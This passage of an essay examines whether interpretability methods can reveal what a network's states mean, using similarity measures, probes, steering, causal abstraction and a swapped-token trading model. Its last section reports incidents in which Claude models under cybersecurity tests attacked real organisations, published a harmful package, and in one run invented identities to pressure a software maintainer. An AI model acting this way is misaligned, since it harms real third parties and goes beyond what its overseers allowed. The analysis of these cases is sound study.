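Multiplying a matrix by a rotation doesn't change its Frobenius norm, so ||Y′X|| and ||Y′Y|| both equal ||X′X||, and the score is ||X′X||² / ||X′X||² = 1. For example, suppose a network with two units responds to four inputs with (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Rotating these responses by a quarter turn gives (0, 1), (0, −1), (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The numerator is 68 and the denominator is √68 · √68 = 68, so the score is 1.

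Stretching the activations unevenly does lower the score. Doubling the first unit's activations in this example, without rotating anything, gives 80 / (√68 · √128), or about 0.86. But if the next layer halves the weights from that unit, the two networks will behave identically, so a score below 1 doesn't prove that they behave differently.

If two networks have matching activations, then Y = X and the score is 1, regardless of what their outputs do. Robots A and B score 1 when their networks go through the same activations, even if their wires run differently. A mechanism that tracks edges on Earth and its duplicate that tracks shadows elsewhere also score 1. The score compares vehicles, so it can't determine whether two states have the same wide content.

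CKA doesn't even distinguish opposite commands. Suppose the networks of robots A and B both output +0.3, but A turns left and B turns right. An engineer repairs B by reversing the sign of its network's output, so that it gives −0.3 and both robots turn left. The output units score 1 both before and after the repair, because reversing a sign is a reflection, and reflections don't change CKA.

The surroundings affect the result through the researchers' choice of which activations to pair. Suppose a network has a hidden unit with activation 0 for red, 1 for yellow and 4 for green, and a copy has a filter over its sensor that swaps red and green light. If the researchers pair activations by the colour of the object, they include the sensors in the comparison. The distances from red to yellow, red to green and yellow to green are then 1, 4 and 3 in the first network and 3, 4 and 1 in the copy,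 and the correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.14. If they pair activations by the signal that reaches the network, they compare the networks alone, and the correlation is 1.

Similar geometry is also weak evidence that two systems work the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring a shared mechanism from similar geometry could explain why studies using representational similarity analysis have reached contradictory conclusions about neural networks and primate vision.

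### Do models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT claimed that networks trained on different kinds of data become more alike inside as they become more capable. They proposed that a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text would both approach the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that a single world of ideal forms lies behind appearances.

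*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of this trend came from how researchers measured it. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (EPFL, 2026), Maria Brbić, who leads the group at the Swiss university, asks why a measure should find any similarity between two random models that have never seen data.

Larger models can look more alike even if they share nothing, partly because they are wider. If two networks have many units and the researchers use few inputs, some units will rise and fall together by chance. For unrelated activations, the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of inputs. Depth has a similar effect because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give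 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that a picture of a dog might go with a text about a bridge, and recalculate the best score. They repeat this many times to find a threshold, t, that unrelated pairs would exceed only about 5% of the time. If s is the original score, the corrected score is (s − t) / (1 − t), or zero if s is below t. For example, an original score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

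They applied this to 1,024 pictures with matching texts, using three families of language models and five families of vision models, which gave 204 pairs of models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure that depends on the whole arrangement of points, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

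A measure based on neighbours hardly changed. For each picture, the researchers list the ten pictures with the closest activations in the vision model. They do the same for the matching text in the language model, then count how many items appear on both lists. Chance accounts for only about 1% of the overlap, however wide the models are. The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. It is a weaker version of the original claim, since models with all the same distances would also have the same neighbours. The correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and they found little evidence for wider convergence but don't rule it out. The language models they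 used (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) are also far behind current ones.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that researchers don't have to choose a single measure. It treats each measure as a test that a pair of models can pass or fail, and describes what the models share by the set of tests they pass. This is a sensible way to avoid arguing over which measure gives the real similarity, because two models can share neighbours without sharing distances.

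Agreement between picture and text models is some evidence that their states are about the same things. A picture of a dog and a sentence about a dog have little in common except the dog, so a similar arrangement of states in both models probably comes from the world that the pictures and texts represent. But this inference depends on knowing where the training data came from. A model trained on Twin Earth's texts would have the same neighbours for "water" as one trained on Earth's, yet Putnam would still say that the word refers to XYZ in the first model and H2O in the second.

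These measures could be applied to robots, because a single network now often controls several kinds of arm or hand. Good performance with every body doesn't show that the network's states match across bodies, since engineers usually specify which body it is controlling and it may process each one differently. A researcher could pair the moments just before two different arms grasp the same cup and compare the middle-layer activations, using shuffled pairs as a baseline. The states could still differ even if the score were 1. If the network represented the choice of arm by adding a fixed amount to some of its activations, subtracting each arm's average would remove that difference from the comparison.

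### Moving a state from one model to another

If two models have similar states, a state taken from one might be usable in the other. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tried this with four small models in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. The models have different numbers of units, so he first trained small networks to translate one model's activations into another's.

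The translation worked fairly well for three pairs of models with similar designs. He gave both models in each pair 20 test questions and checked whether the translated state for each question was closest to the second model's own state for that question. This was true for 45% to 50% of the questions, compared with 5% by chance. With FLAN-T5, which has a different design, the result was no better than chance.

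He then inserted a translated state into the middle of the second model while it processed the prompt "Answer:", and let the model write 25 more tokens. To test whether this text related to the original question, he fed it back into the second model and checked which of the 20 questions had the state closest to the text's. When he moved states from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, the original question was the closest in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). It was never the closest when he inserted the state for a different question. Inserting states had no such effect in the two pairs where Mistral-7B received them, though the translation into Mistral had worked just as well.

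Even the successful trials rarely produced a correct answer. When Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the state for "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area of a triangle. When he inserted the state for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about animals' legs. He concludes that he transferred a vehicle but not its meaning, and cites Hurley for the distinction.

Both parts of that conclusion seem wrong. He didn't move the original vehicle, because the inserted activations were new ones that the translating network had learned to make in the second model's format. When the question was how many wheels a bicycle has, the second model wrote about how many legs an animal has, which suggests that some of the content transferred but the details were lost. The result is also fragile, with seven successes in 30 trials, only ten questions used three times each, and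 a corrected p-value of 0.047. AI agents ran the experiments, drafted the paper and reviewed it before submission.

The paper also shows that CKA can be misleading. In the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA was between 0.013 and 0.015 for the trained models, but 0.81 or more for untrained versions with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit thinks a few very large activations in the trained models distorted the score. The measure based on neighbours gave a more believable order, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the random ones.

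### Whether two networks follow the same algorithm

Two networks might follow the same steps with activations that look different, or different steps with activations that look alike. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to check whether two networks use the same algorithm for a task without first identifying the algorithm. The paper calls a description of such an algorithm an interpretation, and any network that follows the algorithm an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

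Nobody can examine every possible implementation, so Sun and Toneva create a sample. They alter parts of a network that don't matter for the task to make new versions that should still follow the same algorithm. They then test whether a network's activations are closer to those of its altered version or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear formula can turn one set of activations into the other.

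If the networks use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own version about half the time. Let s be the sum of these two fractions. The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

1 − |s − 1|

If both fractions are one half, s is 1 and the score is 1. If each network is always closer to its own version, s is 2 and the score is 0.

They first tested the method on deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, a task with known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method could therefore distinguish algorithms even though all the networks got nearly every answer right.

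Sun and Toneva also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Other researchers had found that the GPT-2 models use one set of components for this task and the Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. If a model with 160 million parameters uses the same algorithm as one with 2.8 billion, researchers can study the smaller one instead. But the method depends on earlier interpretation, because researchers must know which parts matter before they can alter only the parts that don't. For these models, Sun and Toneva relied on the earlier research.

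The answer also depends on how detailed an interpretation has to be. Any network that produces the right outputs implements an interpretation that covers only inputs and outputs, but a complete description of one network's workings fits only networks that work in exactly the same way. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations, but this guarantee is weak when an interpretation is so general that very different networks can implement it.

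Duplicates should have a congruity of about 1, because each is as close to the other's altered versions as to its own. This holds whatever the numbers in the list stand for, such as seats on a bus or runners in a race. It would also hold for two copies of Shagrir's circuit, one adding binary numbers and the other ringing alarm bells. Sun and Toneva accept that one network can have several interpretations, so a high score is compatible with Shagrir's claim that the two copies perform different computations.

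## What interpretability methods can say about a state's meaning

Researchers who study a neural network's internal states usually want to know what those states represent, not only whether they resemble another network's. They might look for the state that represents a particular bridge, or for one that would reveal a plan to deceive someone. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal mechanisms.

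An interpretability method that uses only a network's weights and activations must give the same result for duplicate networks, because they match in both. If the duplicates' states can still be about different things, that result can't settle what either one's states are about.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the assumptions behind it. Duplicates match by definition, but the assumption that they can differ in content is more controversial. Internalists about content deny it, and an externalist may deny it for two copies with the same training history.

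*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't decrypt, to illustrate how much patterns of activity can differ from the computation they are part of. In a toy version, each customer of a server hides a digit by adding a secret key to it and keeping only the last digit of the sum. One customer wants to add 4 and 3 and uses the keys 3 and 5, so she sends 7 and 8. Another wants to add 2 and 2 and uses the keys 5 and 6, so he also sends 7 and 8. The server adds these, keeps the last digit and returns 5 to both. Each customer then subtracts both keys, adding 10 if the result is negative. She gets 7 and he gets 4, both correct.

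The server went through the same states for both customers, and encryption is meant to ensure that no examination of the server could reveal whose numbers those states stood for. An internalist about content could reply that the server's states only ever stood for 7 and 8, but then the content the customers care about isn't in the server.

In practice, nearly all interpretability methods use something researchers know about the network's inputs or effects, as well as its weights and activations. The weakest assumption is therefore that these methods use only weights and activations.

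### Swapping "buy" and "sell"

A language model's network receives and outputs numbers. Software uses a table to turn each token of text into a number, and to turn the network's output back into text. Suppose a firm lets a language model send orders to a stockbroker. In the model's table, 4711 is "buy" and 8120 is "sell". A user types "If the price falls below 50, buy 100 shares". When the price falls, the network outputs 4711 at the start of its order, and the broker buys the shares and confirms "Filled: buy 100".

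Somebody now swaps the two words in a copy's table. The swap could apply to both reading and writing, or to writing alone.

| | Original | Reading and writing swapped | Only writing swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types | buy | sell | buy |
| The network receives | 4711 | 4711 | 4711 |
| The network outputs | 4711 | 4711 | 4711 |
| The broker's order and reply | buy | sell | sell |
| The network receives | 4711 | 4711 | 8120 |

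With both directions swapped, the network goes through the same activations as the original while the broker makes the opposite trade, and the user gets the sale he asked for. The activations would stop matching once a reply used the word "sold" or listed how many shares the firm now owned, because the table swaps only two words. With only the writing swapped, the activations match until the broker's reply comes back, and the user gets a sale he didn't ask for.

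Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active whenever the network is about to output 4711. In the original, it seems to mean "buy". In the copy with both directions swapped, instructions to sell cause it and sales result from it, which are good reasons to think it means "sell". But its training and its relations to the network's other states are reasons to think it still means "buy". If somebody asked this copy what selling is, the network would receive and answer a question about buying. The copy would then write that to sell something is to acquire it for money, which would lead a patient user to suspect that someone had altered the table.

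Swapping any two common English words would probably produce nonsense like this somewhere. A large network's states are related in so many ways that most alternative readings of them fail. This limits the duplication argument, because a researcher who knew nothing about the table might still work out much of it from those relations. But some alternatives fit the relations perfectly, such as reading a state as XYZ instead of H2O.

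### What researchers bring to each method

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. For example, two units might have the activations (2, 1) and (3, 1) before purchases, and (1, 2) and (1, 3) before sales. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 and 2 for the purchases and −1 and −2 for the sales, so a positive score indicates a purchase. The researchers need a record of the trades to know which trade a positive score indicates. With the swapped copy's record, the same subtraction would separate the same activations equally well, but a positive score would indicate a sale.

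In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls this the need for ground truth, and thinks it makes probes hard to use outside small, artificial worlds. The board game Othello is such a world. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, then trained probes to identify from its activations which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. They could train the probes because they knew where the pieces were. When they altered the activations so that the probe's output for e4 changed from black to white, the network produced moves that suited a white piece there.

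Othello also has the exact symmetry that English lacks. The starting position looks the same after a half-turn of the board, so two clubs could label their squares from opposite corners and play the same lists of moves. The network's state for e4 would then correspond to a square near the window in one club and a square near the door in the other. Nothing in the network would tie the state to one of these squares rather than the other, although in both clubs it would correspond to the square that the players call e4.

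Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a two-layer network, to reproduce another network's activations while keeping nearly all the units in its middle layer at zero. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading language model, the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. This training step uses only activations, without labels, so it would find the same units in duplicate systems.

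But researchers have to name the units themselves, and they called one the Golden Gate Bridge unit because passages and pictures of the bridge activated it. According to Chalmers, just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude did much of the interpreting. He also notes that other bridges could activate the Golden Gate unit, and that a unit labelled "sycophancy" was active when the model flattered someone, which it could do without a concept of flattery. If researchers fed ordinary texts to the copy with the swapped table, they would find that the unit for 4711 responds to the word "sell".

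The units also depend on the autoencoder. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which experimenters' choices produce finer or coarser features, with no agreed way to decide which features to use. They doubt that there must be one correct way to divide up a network, and suggest judging each division by what it helps people explain or control.

Nobody can label millions of units by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. They test a label by checking whether it predicts which new passages will activate the unit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a label can pass this test without the unit having any effect on what the model does. Such labels can even score highly when the structure they describe is random.

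A feature can also be labeled by the words it makes more likely. Each token has a list of weights in the network's last layer, and multiplying these by the feature's direction shows how far the feature raises or lowers that token's score. Suppose the result is +3 for token 4711 and −2 for token 8120. These numbers come from the network's weights, but turning 4711 into a word requires the table that matches token numbers to words.

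### Changing a state to see what happens

Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature and watching the effects. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Such experiments rule out the worry that a feature merely accompanies the behaviour, which is a serious worry for probes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can encode grammatical properties they don't need for the task they were trained on.

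Researchers can easily claim too much for an intervention, however. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model refusing a request. If a probe can predict refusals from one layer, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable there. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that the change works under the conditions they tested. Neither result shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new trick for getting around the model's rules. Hu and colleagues add that when researchers disable one component, later ones sometimes compensate, so the measured effect also depends on the rest of the network.

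Kevin Meng and colleagues found the layer of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited it so that the model would write "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit changed more than one sentence. But other researchers found that such edits often work in only one direction. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so "a belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is too generous a label for the edited state.

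Chalmers divides the main theories of content into those based on information (what a state correlates with) and those based on use (what it directs behaviour towards). Probes and labels from texts rely on information, while steering relies on use. He reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several candidates for a state's content.

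The two can also conflict. In the trading model with only its writing swapped, a researcher who checked which instructions activate the feature would label it "buy", while a colleague who amplified the same feature and watched the orders would label it "sell". They could not determine who was right by measuring the network further.

### Matching a network to a simpler program

Causal abstraction is a more ambitious method. Researchers write down a simple program that might describe what a network is doing, match groups of activations to the program's variables, and test whether changing one has the same effect as changing the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition in a form equivalent to this:

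τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

L is the network and H is the program. The change i is one the researchers make to the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the program. Run gives the values of all the variables once the calculation finishes, and τ translates the network's values into the program's. The condition requires that changing the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change to the program.

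One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It shows a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and the correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The program sets a variable B1 to 1 if the shapes match and a variable B2 to 1 if the faces match, then answers yes if B1 and B2 are equal. When both pairs match, changing B2 to 0 should therefore change the answer from yes to no. To test this on a network, researchers can record the activations that correspond to B2 in a run where the faces differ and insert them into a run where the faces match. Geiger and others had found in 2024 that a trained network passes tests of this type, but only after the researchers rotate the space of its activations to find the right groups.

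Geiger and colleagues say that this part of the network represents whether the faces have the same expression, but they assume from the start that the inputs represent shapes and faces and that the output represents a yes or a no. They put aside the question of how the inputs and outputs get these contents.

That assumption matters. Suppose that in both face inputs, 1 stands for a smile and 0 for a frown. B2 is 1 when the inputs are equal, so it means "same expression". It would still mean that if the coding were reversed in both inputs. But if the coding were reversed in only one, equal inputs would come from different expressions, and B2 would mean "different expression". The causal structure determines what B2 means given what the inputs mean, but it doesn't determine what the inputs mean.

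Even with the inputs settled, researchers have to choose which program to describe the network with. Geiger and colleagues accept the common requirement that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Suppose the network treats one pair of unlike faces as alike. If the simple program is the standard, this is a mistake. A more complicated program that included the exception would describe the network perfectly, so the network would never count as wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest a reason, again from outside the network, to prefer the simple program. It may explain more, for example if a larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it.

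### From concepts to beliefs and goals

A correct list of the concepts active in a model would not show how the model combines them. Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". The list also would not show whether the system believes something or aims at it. He therefore argues for propositional interpretability, which would identify a system's attitudes, such as beliefs, goals and probabilities, towards whole propositions. His long-term aim is a "thought log" that records the important attitudes as they occur. An entry for a chess program might record that its goal is to win and that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a certain queen move winning.

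Current methods are a long way from being able to read out whatever propositions a network's internal state represents. A probe can only test for a proposition that researchers chose beforehand, and autoencoders find concepts more readily than propositions. Feng and colleagues went further in 2024, using sentences about where people live. They trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, and used a third to work out which name the network had linked with which country. Together, the probes recovered whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only of a few kinds chosen in advance. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is already in sentences, but it is often a false account of why the model gave that answer.

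A thought log for the original trading model might contain the goal that the firm should own 100 more shares. A log based only on weights and activations would have to give the same goal for the copy with both directions swapped, even though that copy is selling shares at its user's request. Chalmers, however, also includes the system's inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its environment, among the facts to interpret from. The duplication argument is therefore no objection to his programme, but it shows that a log can't omit those facts. The log would also need the table, because inputs and outputs recorded as token numbers are the same for both systems.

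### Whether the labels belong to the network

In their earlier book, Cappelen and Dever argued only that what a system's states are about depends partly on facts outside the system. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they make a stronger claim about interpretability. They think ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and goals, but that mechanistic methods can't reveal them, because detecting an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state.

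To show that it is not sufficient, Cappelen and Dever imagine researchers who find the picture that most strongly activates one unit of an animal classifier. The researchers see a dog's snout in the picture and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the picture is just an arrangement of pixels, and that it was the researchers who called it a snout. Something about the network itself has to make the unit a snout detector. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, they say, that wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

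They allow that a picture might be of snouts because snouts reliably cause it, but they don't think interpretability tools can establish this. That seems too strict. Researchers can show the network thousands of photographs with and without snouts, and can switch the unit off to see whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs. A method that includes these tests provides evidence about causes and use, which many theories of content require. The objection is sound against a method that leaves them out, but few people would rely on such a method alone.

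Cappelen and Dever use the example of following rules to argue that detection is not necessary. A speaker might produce sentences by shortcuts, such as changing a few words in a sentence she remembers, while a separate part of her brain stores the grammar and occasionally corrects the shortcuts. They think she is following the rules of grammar even when only the shortcuts are running. The corrections could also come from other people, in which case the rules wouldn't be in her head at all. Similarly, a model might carry out a step of logic without any internal event that a probe could identify as that step. This is a plausible account of which rule somebody is following, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know when a model will go wrong, because the shortcuts determine its mistakes.

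Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, is more hopeful about what researchers can find, partly because his claim is more modest. He argues that some of what language models do depends on internal representations and not just on a huge table of memorised responses. On his account, a system represents something if one of its states carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

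When researchers trained the Othello network without a quarter of the possible games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, including in positions that were not in its training data. In another experiment, researchers gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour names with the numbers screens use for colours, then tested it on colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. When the researchers rotated the colours, so that every name went with a new number but the relations between colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%. Its weights were the same in both conditions, and the examples in the prompt determined which colour a name stood for.

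Yetman doesn't require a representation to lead to success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost systematically, but she is still using a map of Toronto. Robot B is similar, because its crossed wires make it hit boxes as systematically as robot A avoids them. It would be odd to say that only A's network represents where the box is.

But the four conditions don't always determine which of two things a state represents. Yetman measures information by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

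I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is what remains once Y is known. Let X be the next trade and Y the feature that is active before 4711. If purchases and sales are equally common, H(X) is 1 bit. If the feature is always active before one type of trade and never before the other, H(X|Y) is 0, so the feature carries 1 bit of information about the trade, whichever type it precedes. We can tell from the amount of information that the feature distinguishes purchases from sales, but not which one it stands for. Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only features of text. The cautious answer, that the feature represents the token 4711, is the same for both copies.

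Rosario Freytes (2026), in *Architecture Before the Formula*, defends "deep learning externalism", the view that an operation's role in a computation depends on what produces its inputs and what receives its outputs. "External" here means outside whichever part of the computation someone has chosen to study, so a layer's surroundings can be the other layers of the same network. Duplicate networks share all of these layers, so the view gives no reason to think that duplicates differ in what their states are about. It is closer to the dispute about whether a circuit's connections help determine what it computes than to Putnam's claim about water.

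### Which uses survive

One reply to the duplication argument is that interpretability can work with narrow content alone. Chalmers thinks that all mental states have both narrow and wide content, and that narrow content may be enough for many purposes. For example, a log could record that a system has a belief about the clear liquid around here, rather than a belief about water. This description would be correct on both Earth and Twin Earth.

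Narrow content is enough to predict a network's output, because duplicates produce the same outputs. It may also be enough for some lie detectors. Researchers have trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, hoping to detect when the model writes something it doesn't believe. Williams and colleagues point out that some of these probes did badly on new kinds of statement, and that a state has to guide what the system does before it counts as a belief. If researchers can overcome these problems, a probe only has to find a conflict between two states. For example, if the feature that normally precedes 4711 is active but the network outputs 8120, an alarm could report the conflict even if no one knows what the numbers stand for. But narrow content can't help a supervisor block large sales, because the same states lead to sales in one copy and purchases in another.

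Another reply is that copies of a model share a training history, which fixes what their states are about. Chalmers mentions in passing that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use, and cites Mandelkern and Linzen. If that is right, researchers can label a feature in one copy and use the label in every other copy, which is very useful to a company that runs thousands of them. But the training history doesn't cover names that a copy picks up in conversation. A supervisor who relied on it would also misread the swapped trading model, because 4711 was associated with buying in training, but the order that goes to the broker is to sell.

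The supervisor can easily fix this by looking at the order. More generally, engineers don't need a theory of content to record the conditions under which they tested a label, including the table and whatever the model's outputs were connected to, and to test the label again when any of these change.

Somebody who takes this attitude may decide that the labels are only useful glosses, which is how Egan sees descriptions in terms of edges and shadows. Lampinen and colleagues are similarly practical, and will call a pattern of activity a representation to the extent that researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. This is a good standard for steering a model and for setting off alarms. Cappelen and Dever also accept that interpretability might help people get the behaviour they want from a model, and say its findings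 could support conclusions about thought if philosophers supplied the further argument.

However, researchers tend to write glosses for the states that are easiest to find. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to sort its inputs in two independent ways, one simple and one complicated. It did both perfectly on new examples, but the simple distinction accounted for over 50% of the variation in its last internal layer and the complicated one for only about 5%. A list of glosses based on the strongest signals could easily miss something that the network relies on just as much. If it missed a model's intention to get around its supervisors, that would be a serious omission even if every other gloss were accurate.

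The view that labels are glosses also leaves open whether a model really has a goal, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model can lie or be harmed. Scientists can still use models under this view. Suppose that a network trained on market prices has a state that becomes active before crashes, and researchers label it "panic selling". Hu and colleagues would treat that label as a hypothesis about markets, since the network may predict crashes through a different process from the one that causes them. To test the hypothesis, the researchers would need to find out what the sellers were doing.

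## The same model with simulated tools and with real ones

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to cancel a hotel booking or send an email. Suppose a hotel gives a model a prompt describing a tool called "cancel_booking". When a guest asks the model to cancel booking 5512, it writes a call consisting of the tool's name and the booking number. The hotel's software recognises the call, deletes the booking from the records and adds the line "Booking 5512 cancelled" to the conversation. The model reads this line and tells the guest that the booking has been cancelled.

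The tool binding is the link between a tool's name and what a call to that tool does. The hotel can change the binding without changing the model. During testing, for example, the hotel might send every call to a practice program that can't reach the records.

Two copies of the model still match after a change like this only if they receive the same text. If the engineers add "practice version" to one copy's description of the tool, the copies' activations differ from those words onwards, even if both write the same tool call.

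If the engineers change only the binding and neither copy makes random choices, the copies match while they read the guest's request and write the call. If the real tool then returns "Booking 5512 cancelled, £84 refunded" and the practice program returns "Booking 5512 cancelled", the copies match through the word "cancelled" and differ after it.

If the practice program returns exactly what the real tool would have returned, the copies' internal states match to the end. Both copies tell the guest that the booking is gone, which is true only for the copy with the real tool. This is like replaying one network's inputs to another, except that the practice program has to respond to whatever the copy writes. Its responses would have to keep matching the real tool's even if the model looked up the booking again or measured how long the reply took.

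### What the models took their targets to be

In 2026, some models under test had real tools that their prompts described as simulated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the tests, a model had to get into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. Neither company knew. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

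Real websites returned text that a sealed network would not have, so these runs did not duplicate runs in a sealed network. The text gave the models evidence about where they were, and they interpreted it differently.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' false, though arguably reasonable, belief that the real systems were simulations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also blamed motivated reasoning. In a longer analysis in September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows what each model seemed to think its targets were, based on the reasoning it wrote before acting and its answers when researchers paused a copy of the run to question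 it.

| Model | What it took its targets to be | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | parts of a simulated internet | its reasoning treated results as simulated at 72% of its actions and as clearly real at 1% |
| Internal research model | parts of a replica of the internet, including other contestants' machines | it concluded that the internet was simulated in 75% of replays |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | a real company taking part in the exercise | it answered that the company was real 89% of the time, and that it had permission 75% of the time |
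| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | machines belonging to the exercise | 87% of its passages of reasoning treated them this way, and none called the environment simulated |

Not all the models thought their targets were simulated. Opus 4.7 correctly believed the company was real, but it also believed, wrongly, that the company had agreed to take part.

The internal research model examined at length whether the internet it was using was real. It found genuine security certificates, which suggested that it was, but one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model thought was too fast for the real internet. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Mythos 5 checked much less. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing a harmful software package on the real internet would not be acceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026, and published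 the package, which 15 real systems installed.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from that run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so during the task.

### One intention or two

Suppose one copy of a model attacks a real company while a duplicate attacks a practice machine that returns the same text. An internalist about content would prefer to say that the copies have the same intention with different outcomes, like two actors who each fire what they think is a prop gun when one of the guns is loaded. Many externalists would prefer to say that the intentions differ, because one is about a company and the other is about a practice machine. On either view, if both copies think the target is simulated, neither intends to harm a real company *as* a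 real company.

A duplicate of Opus 4.7 in a perfect simulation would make the reverse of the usual mistake by taking a simulated company for a real one. It would intend to break into a real company that had agreed to the attack, but no such company would exist. The copy with real tools would be right that the company existed and wrong only in believing that it had agreed.

To find out which beliefs mattered, Anthropic edited the transcripts and let the models continue from the edited versions. Opus 4.7 acted against the real site in about 69% of replays without edits, and in about 67% when a record was added showing that the company had existed for years. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read data without changing anything. A more forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's intention therefore seems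 to have depended on believing it had permission, and "attack this company, which has agreed to it" describes that intention fairly well.

In replays with Mythos 5, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. With these signs, the model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. It stopped using its original route only when a line in the results explicitly stated that the server was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

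Mythos 5's intention is therefore better described as "publish this package unless there is a clear statement that the target is real" than as "attack a simulation", since it was about as likely to go ahead when it doubted that the target was simulated. The same description would fit a duplicate in a sealed test, because duplicates have the same dispositions. Someone who pulls a trigger without checking the gun is reckless even if the gun turns out to be empty, and the duplicate would likewise be as reckless as Mythos 5 even though it would cause no harm.

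These experiments have limits. Anthropic studied its own models, used language models to grade many of the results, and started the replays from transcripts in which the model was already well into its task.

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to attribute to a false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code. According to Scientific American, the maintainer rejected the code and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

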